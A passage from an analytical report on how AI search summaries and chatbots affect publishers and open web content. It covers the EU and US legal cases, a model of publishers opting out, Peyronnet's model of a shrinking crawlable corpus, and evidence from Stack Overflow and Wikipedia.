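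Because Mehta dismissed all three cases on the written complaints, no American court has weighed the evidence on how much traffic overviews take. As of early December 2026, none of the publishers appears to have appealed. The 2024 monopoly finding they relied on is under appeal, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9. A reversal would weaken the publishers' position, and even if the finding stands, they would still have to overcome Mehta's other objections.

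### The European Commission

The Commission's investigation followed a 2025 complaint by the Independent Publishers Alliance. The investigation concerns whether Google uses publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in search. It also covers Google's use of YouTube videos for AI.

European law suits this complaint better than American law. The EU treaties forbid a dominant company from imposing unfair trading conditions, whether or not it has made an agreement, so the objection that defeated Penske would matter less. The Commission must still define a market and show that the conditions are unfair. If Google's new control works for users across the EU, the part of the complaint about publishers' ability to refuse will be weaker, and the dispute will be mostly about payment.

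In April, The Capitol Forum's *Dismissal of News Publisher Suit Against Google's AI Summaries Is Setback* (2026) reported that European regulators were looking at opt-outs. Their investigation was still open in June, when the CMA published its decision and listed the investigation among the developments it would follow. EU antitrust cases have no deadline, and the Commission took six and a half years to fine Google in its case about shopping results.

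### Copyright in a summary

Copyright could give publishers a claim that doesn't depend on Google's market power. It protects an article's wording and arrangement but not its facts, so anyone may report a newspaper's findings in their own words. A summary risks infringing copyright when it follows the original's wording or arrangement too closely.

Most well-known rulings on AI and copyright concern training, but *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* concerns a model that retrieves articles and answers from them. Publishers including Condé Nast and *The Atlantic* accused Cohere, a Canadian AI company, of producing summaries that replaced their articles. In November 2025 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, refused to dismiss that part of the case. She accepted that a summary might infringe copyright without copying word for word, if its expression was close enough to the article's. The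 ruling let the publishers try to prove their claim, but it did not decide whether fair use, the American exception for certain kinds of copying, would protect Cohere.

A short overview that combines one fact from each of nine pages resembles any single article much less than the summaries in that case did. Copyright therefore looks more useful against a chatbot or AI browser that condenses one article on request than against AI Overviews.

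The EU also gives press publishers a separate right over online uses of their articles, with an exception for very short extracts. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice how that right applies when Google's chatbot answers with text from a news site. Even a clear right may not bring payment. One response to the CMA's consultation argued that the European right had let publishers refuse the use of their articles or demand a fee, but that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined it.

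### What an opt-out is worth

The CMA hopes that letting publishers opt out of AI features will help them negotiate with Google. Opting out helps a site only if Google then stops showing the overview. If Google writes the same overview from other pages, the site's ordinary listing still appears below a complete answer, which no longer links to the site.

Let *L* be the monthly income that overviews cost a site, *c* the income it earns from links inside them, and *q* the share of those overviews that Google would stop showing if the site left. Then

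gain from opting out = *qL* − (1 − *q*)*c*

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *c* ÷ (*L* + *c*).

The small site from earlier sections would earn $1,500 a month from search without overviews, and overviews reduce that by $240. If 8% of the remaining $1,260 comes through links in overviews, the share of clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, *c* is about $100. The site then gains by leaving only if at least 29% of the overviews disappear. One site that opted out estimated that it got 21% of its Google clicks from AI features, and at that share the threshold is just over half. These thresholds are somewhat too high, because some people who no longer see the site in the overview will click its ordinary listing instead.

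A single site can rarely reach either figure if its content is easy to replace. Suppose that *m* publishers carry the fact that an overview needs, and that each opts out with probability *x*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them have left is *x* raised to the power *m*:

| Publishers carrying the fact | Half of publishers opt out | 90% opt out | 99% opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
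| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 22 | Almost zero | 10% | 80% |

The last row uses the average that Mobius and colleagues found for facts about a heavily reported war. Even if nine in ten publishers left, Google could still find a source for 90% of such facts. Google might drop an overview sooner, when the remaining sources were few or poor. It might also keep an overview that had no sources left, because the CMA doesn't require it to remove what its models have already learned. That wouldn't help with new events, though.

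Publishers would find it difficult to withdraw together, partly because their interests differ. Many of the pages that overviews cite aren't on the first page of ordinary results, so overviews may bring their owners readers they wouldn't otherwise have. Those owners have good reason to stay when others leave, and their pages would be enough to answer many questions. Competing publishers could also break competition law by agreeing to withdraw.

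Staying out can also reduce a site's visits, as it did for German outlets that didn't opt in to Google News in 2014. Sites that use the British control should lose fewer visits than those outlets did, because they keep their ordinary listing.

Page-level control should help most with content that nobody else has. A newspaper could withhold an exclusive investigation but leave its weather reports in, since removing those would change nothing. Other outlets can report what the investigation found, though, so the advantage may last only hours. It lasts longer for a database, a specialist archive or a test of products that nobody else has measured.

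Even then, the publisher may not get paid. Google can probably drop an overview without immediately losing much advertising income, since hiding overviews had no detectable effect on advertising clicks in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. The main risk for Google is that some people may take their questions to a chatbot instead. A site with unique pages would want at least the $240 a month that it could recover by leaving the overviews. Google could refuse and show the ordinary results, and the site would then get its readers back but no licence fee.

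## Whether open content shrinks when visits stop paying for it

A site that can neither win back its lost visits nor charge for its pages has less money to write new ones, which leaves answer engines with less to draw on. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models this concern mathematically, using the economics of fishing. Boats that share a sea can catch fish faster than the fish reproduce, and no single boat has much reason to hold back. In the model, the shared resource is the crawlable corpus, meaning all the pages that crawlers can read. Reading a page doesn't use it up, but the engine takes away the visit that would have paid for the next page.

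### Why the best publishers leave first

Peyronnet gives each publisher a quality *θ* between 0 and 1, and writes *e* for the fraction of a page's value that an engine keeps without sending a visit back. A plain list of links has *e* = 0, and an answer that replaces every visit has *e* = 1. A publisher that stays open to the engine's crawler earns

*r*(1 − *e*)*θ*

where *r* is the search income per unit of quality when answers replace no visits. A publisher that closes earns

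*ωθ* − *κ*

where *ω* is what subscriptions, licences and direct readers pay per unit of quality, and *κ* is a fixed cost of closing, the same for good sites and bad ones.

Take an example in which publishers' quality runs evenly from 0 to 1, *r* = 1, *ω* = 0.6 and *κ* = 0.2. If engines keep nothing, the best publisher earns 1 by staying open and 0.4 by closing. At *e* = 0.6 its open income has also fallen to 0.4, so up to that point nobody leaves. At *e* = 0.8 the choices look like this:

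| Quality *θ* | Income if open | Income if closed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Closes |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Closes |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Indifferent, so stays |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 | Stays |

The better half of publishers have closed their pages to non-subscribers, and the average quality of the pages still open has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25. Better publishers close first because they have more to gain from subscribers, while closing costs every publisher the same. In general, a publisher closes once *θ* exceeds *κ* ÷ (*ω* − *r*(1 − *e*)).

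When *e* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the alternatives pay more per unit of quality than search does, but not by enough to cover *κ*. Engines could therefore raise *e* for a long time without anyone leaving.

Peyronnet cites research in which about 25% of the thousand most popular sites restricted AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. This is only weak evidence that higher-quality sites block more often, because popularity isn't the same as quality.

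### How the open pages shrink

Publishers that stay open also earn less, so they write less, and they may change what they write. Peyronnet expects them to move towards live data, interactive tools and other material that dates quickly, because a guide that stays useful for years is the easiest kind of page for an engine to summarise.

Let *N* be the volume of usable open content, as a share of the most that readers' attention and the supply of topics could support. If time runs in years, then in the example

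new content per year = *nN*(1 − *N*), with *n* = (1 − *e*) × the combined quality of the open publishers

content lost per year = (0.1 + 0.1*e*)*N*

The first formula also contains a productivity factor, which converts income into content and is 1 here. The combined quality is ½ until somebody leaves. The corpus settles where gains and losses match, at *N* = 1 − (0.1 + 0.1*e*) ÷ *n*:

| Share kept by engines, *e* | Renewal rate *n* | Loss rate | Where the corpus settles |
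|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 80% of capacity |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 63% |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.18 | Dies out |

Raising *e* from 0 to 0.3 shrinks the corpus by 17 points, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.6 shrinks it by another 43. Above about 0.62, new content can't replace the old at any volume, so the corpus shrinks toward zero. At *e* = 0.8, it eventually shrinks by about 14% a year. Below 0.62, the corpus recovers if engines start sending visits again.

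### What engines would choose

Peyronnet measures an engine's payoff as *e* × average quality × volume. A short-sighted engine treats volume as fixed, so by its calculation raising *e* only increases the payoff until good publishers start to leave. In the example, it sets *e* to 0.6. A far-sighted engine accounts for the effect on the corpus and sets *e* to 0.42. Starting from a corpus at 80%, the short-sighted engine has the higher payoff at first, 0.24 against 0.17. Once the corpus has adjusted, its payoff falls to 0.06 and the far-sighted engine's falls to 0.11.

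The short-sighted engine stops just before the point of collapse only because of the numbers chosen here. If publishers turned income into content a quarter less efficiently, that point would fall from 0.62 to 0.58 and the same engine would cross it.

Competition makes things worse. When several engines share the corpus, each gets the whole benefit of raising its own rate and bears only part of the harm, so even far-sighted engines take too much. The socially best rate also depends on what people get out of search. Suppose that an answer is worth 2 to a user and a visit is worth 1, per unit of content. The example then gives:

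| Who sets the rate | *e* | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Users, in their own long-run interest | 0.18 | 71% |
| A planner who counts users and engine together | 0.29 | 63% |
| One far-sighted engine | 0.42 | 51% |
| Two far-sighted engines | 0.50 | 40% |
| Five far-sighted engines | 0.58 | 26% |
| One short-sighted engine | 0.60 | 20% |

Users come first in this table although, at any given moment, they prefer more answers and fewer visits. Each user's clicks are too few to change the corpus, so no user gains by giving up the convenience. Satisfaction with a given corpus always rises with *e*, so a company or regulator that raised *e* whenever users seemed happier would get no warning from that measure.

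As the number of engines grows, the far-sighted rate rises towards the limit, where the corpus and everyone's payoff vanish. Peyronnet's proof assumes that the harm from each further increase in *e* keeps growing. That assumption fails just above 0.6 in this example, but the rows in the table still hold. Short-sighted competitors are much more dangerous. With four of them, each gains by exceeding any rate they share, so they end up keeping everything.

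Google dominates search, so the one-engine rows are probably closest to the present. Peyronnet notes that the concentration of the market matters, rather than the number of engines. Oddly, this implies that successful rivals to Google could be bad for publishers.

### What would keep the corpus alive

Peyronnet proposes seven mechanisms. An engine acting alone could promise a minimum number of visits in return for the pages it crawls, or give a short answer and leave the full data on the source's site. Three others involve payment: a price per crawl, a share of each answer for its sources, and a licence priced by how much new material a publisher produces. Publishers could also bargain as a group, and the law could enforce machine-readable terms of use.

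The licence for new material differs most from existing deals, which often pay for an archive. If such licences paid open publishers half as much as they still earned from visits at *e* = 0.6, new content would grow by half, and the corpus would settle at 47% instead of 20%.

Payment doesn't stop engines from competing to take more, though, so Peyronnet also wants them to keep less. Two far-sighted engines that agreed to drop from 0.50 to 0.42 would raise their combined payoff by about 7%, and five dropping from 0.58 would raise theirs by 45%. But each engine would gain more by breaking the agreement, and a 7% increase gives two engines little reason to negotiate one.

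In the model, if a regulation halved the cost of closing, from 0.2 to 0.1, publishers would start to leave at *e* = 0.5 and the corpus would collapse beyond about 0.52. Lowering this cost helps only if engines respond by keeping less. Peyronnet therefore wants a third option between open and closed, where a site admits crawlers on stated conditions.

### Where the model is weakest

The prediction that the corpus can die out depends on Peyronnet's assumption that new content is proportional to existing content, as the number of young fish depends on the number of adults. But a person can start a website however few others there are. Without that assumption, the corpus settles at *n* ÷ (*n* + loss rate), which is 83% at *e* = 0, 56% at 0.6 and 12% at 0.8, and it reaches zero only when engines keep everything. The assumption has some merit, since an established site's archive helps pay for its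 new articles. Still, it is much safer to conclude that the corpus will shrink than that it will die out.

In the model, a closed publisher also earns nothing from search. This matches a site that blocks Google's crawler, which hardly any sites do. A site keeps its place in the ordinary results if it blocks only OpenAI's crawlers or uses Google's new control over its AI features. Its pages may also stay free to human readers. The model's corpus is what engines can read, so it could shrink while the web that people read stays the same size.

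Peyronnet leaves income from sources other than search out of the choice between open and closed, because the publisher receives it either way. That is correct for the choice, but this income also pays for writing. If half of every publisher's original income doesn't depend on search, and productivity is adjusted so that the corpus still starts at 80%, the corpus settles at 54% instead of 20% at *e* = 0.6. The limit rises only to about 0.68, because good publishers still leave.

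Such income isn't entirely safe either. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that non-profit sites find donors among their visitors, just as news sites find subscribers.

A lot of writing doesn't depend on visits. A company that sells sealant gains when an answer recommends its brand, whether or not anyone opens its guide to resealing a shower. A researcher may write for reputation and a gardener for fun. Some of these people might write more if answer engines gave them a bigger audience. The total amount of open content could then stay steady, with more pages from people who have something to sell and fewer from reviewers who relied on advertising income.

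AI also reduces the work of writing, which increases productivity in the model. Doubling productivity would raise the corpus at *e* = 0.6 to 60%. But the model counts usable content, and a page that a language model assembles from other pages may add very little of it. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) also describes how, when rivals can use AI to reuse good work, its creator loses part of the advantage and may put in less effort next time.

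Peyronnet also cites the old estimate that AI Overviews cut Wikipedia's traffic by about 15%, which Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan have since reduced to about 5%. None of the theorems depends on that number, but it affects where the web now sits on the curve. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, overviews removed roughly 15% of clicks across all searches. Setting *e* = 0.15 puts the example's corpus at 73%. If every search lost 38% of its clicks, as those with overviews did, the corpus would be at 55%. Nobody has measured the other parameters, so these percentages only show that current losses lie on the flatter part of the curve.

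### Models in which AI improves shared knowledge

*Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (Gans, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about sites that run on volunteers. The paper is inspired by Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions without pay. A volunteer gains a little whenever anyone answers a question, and a little more from answering it personally, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to answer.

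If an AI answers all the easy questions, the ones people still post are harder, so the next volunteer is less likely to answer them. Volunteers then have less reason to wait for someone else, and they take on questions they would previously have left.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the size of the effect. The personal effort of answering ranges from 0 to 1. Any answer is worth 1 to each volunteer, a one-round delay reduces that value by 10%, and the personal reward for answering cancels the basic burden of writing. Without AI, volunteers answer whenever the effort is below 0.28. If AI handles everything up to 0.20, they answer up to 0.38. People write fewer answers, covering a range of 0.18 instead of 0.28, but people and AI together cover 0.38.

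Gans lists conditions that could undo this. A site funded by advertising might lose so much revenue that it can't pay its fixed costs and closes, in which case AI companies might have to support it. Volunteers might also enjoy answering questions less, because fewer users are there to thank them or because they dislike giving free material to commercial AI companies. An AI company could pay people for answers instead, but in Gans's model it wouldn't pay for all the answers worth having.

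Gans and Peyronnet don't really contradict each other, because Gans describes people who write for the sake of writing on a site that stays open, while Peyronnet describes publishers who need the money from visits.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a more pessimistic model, which leaves out advertising. It assumes that a good decision needs both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make the effort to learn about their own situation also add a little to general knowledge. An AI agent that gives good personal advice removes the reason for that effort, so general knowledge stops growing. If people readily cut their effort and the agent is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. In the model, more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off, while better ways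 of pooling what people know always help.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) criticises this model on several grounds. The collapse depends on how readily people cut their effort, which nobody has measured. The model also assumes that AI can't produce general knowledge itself, which looks doubtful in late 2026. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026), though otherwise gloomy about AI's effect on shared work, counts some of AI's mathematical results as groundbreaking. But AI that can prove a theorem still can't attend a council meeting or test a vacuum cleaner, and much of the content that advertising pays for requires that kind of work.

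How the AI is built may also matter. According to Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*), systems that pool knowledge on one topic or from one community reliably improve what people learn. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one question. If a global system updates too quickly on what people already believe, no setting makes it reliably helpful.

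### Stack Overflow

The best-documented fall in supply is at Stack Overflow itself. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT launched | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

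The counts leave out deleted questions, so they change over time. PPC Land (2026) reported 1,442 questions for July, and a later query returned 1,175. Moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the number of questions asked has probably fallen more steeply than the counts show.

The number of questions was falling long before ChatGPT, and many programmers blame the site's habit of closing beginners' questions as duplicates, often rudely. But the decline became much faster after ChatGPT launched, going from about 7% a year since the peak to about 71% a year. If the earlier trend had continued, the site would still have received about 80,000 questions in September.

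Early estimates of ChatGPT's effect were much smaller and less certain. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* collects several of them, including falls of 25% and 14% in activity on Stack Overflow, and warns that they could be drift. Drift can't explain a fall as large as 99%, though it can explain one of 14%. The paper's own comparison on Reddit found that posts asking for information rose by about 5% relative to hobby forums, and it rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts didn't hide a decline, because their share rose only two to three points more in the information forums than in the hobby forums. However, the comparison covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, when chatbots were far weaker.

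It is less clear who has stopped contributing. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) followed questions from 2020 to 2025 and found that easy ones declined, almost entirely on topics where the site already had plenty of material, while difficult ones became more common. This is what Gans would expect. But September's 969 questions are 0.9% of the number in November 2022, so the site now gets fewer difficult questions too, unless they made up less than 1% of the total then.

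Studies disagree about which contributors are leaving question-and-answer sites. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarizes earlier work showing that newer users left and experienced ones stayed. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study that tracked 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that the most highly rated left fastest. AI may also bring in some replacements. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) finds that it helps less experienced users write more answers, though other users don't value those answers equally.

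Stack Overflow says it is doing fine. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes a reply in which the company reports that 64% of respondents to its developer survey visit less often for simple questions, but that developers also ask more advanced ones and come to check what AI has told them. More than 30,000 people took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), although people who answer a site's survey presumably like the site more than most people do. The company now concentrates on a product that organises knowledge inside businesses, and AI developers use its archive to train their models.

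People stopped writing questions and answers on Stack Overflow because a chatbot replies in seconds. Lost advertising didn't cause this collapse, because the site never shared its advertising income with them. Stack Overflow is therefore strong evidence that AI can drive contributors away from an open site, but weak evidence for Peyronnet's mechanism, in which content shrinks because sites lose income.

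Some of the knowledge still exists but is no longer public. For example, a solution that a programmer would once have posted online now stays in a private chat history. Vincent, in *How we can understand, and react to, the complicated impacts of AI*, calls this a "quasi-enclosure", in which AI companies collect people's contributions in pools they control and return them to the public as a heavily subsidised service. Vincent adds that the service prompts some work that nobody would otherwise have done.

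### Wikipedia and other volunteers

Wikipedia has fared much better. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan review a study by Lyu and colleagues, who found that after ChatGPT launched, popular, recently created articles lost more readers if they resembled what ChatGPT would write. The evidence that people also edited them less was weaker.

In interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025), experienced editors said language models had helped them write about new subjects, and one had noticed that other people now corrected his edits less often. Newcomers used the models to fill gaps in their knowledge. The people interviewed had chosen to use the tools, and others have had to clean up after less careful users. According to *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with a language model because so many were unacceptable. Open-source software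 projects have had similar trouble with large numbers of useless code changes.

Easier writing therefore creates work that Peyronnet's productivity factor leaves out, because somebody has to read the submissions and reject most of them. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), volunteers described a growing burden of moderating posts that might have been written by AI. Some also lost motivation when their platform made a deal with an AI company, because the platform earned money from work they had done for free. Licensing deals, which are meant to sustain the supply of content, may reduce it on volunteer sites unless the volunteers see some benefit.

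### Sites that lived on advertising

Peyronnet's mechanism should appear most clearly at commercial publishers. In the period that Zhao and Berman studied, which ends as AI Overviews arrived, large publishers didn't speed up their production of articles, and most of the growth in their web addresses came from images. Newsroom hiring held up. Their move towards interactive pages fits Peyronnet's prediction that publishers will favour material that engines can't easily summarise. But search referrals to these publishers were stable until May 2024, so the large losses of search income that matter in the model came later.

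It is hard to attribute individual closures and layoffs, such as the end of The Planet D and the layoffs at *Business Insider*, to AI with confidence. Small sites have always closed in large numbers, usually without anyone reporting it. To show that AI has raised the closure rate, researchers would have to follow a fixed list of small sites from before 2024 and compare closures among those that answer simple questions with closures among those that don't.

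New paywalls would be a sharper test, because Peyronnet predicts that the best publishers will put them up first, after a period in which almost nobody does. A rise in paywalls wouldn't be enough on its own, since newspapers were moving to subscriptions well before ChatGPT, when advertising money was already going to Google and Facebook. The rise would have to be larger among sites that had lost more search visits. Many small sites may never consider a paywall. A recipe blog with no loyal readers has little to sell behind one, so when its visits stop bringing in money, the owner is more likely to post less often, or to stop and leave the old pages online for crawlers to read.
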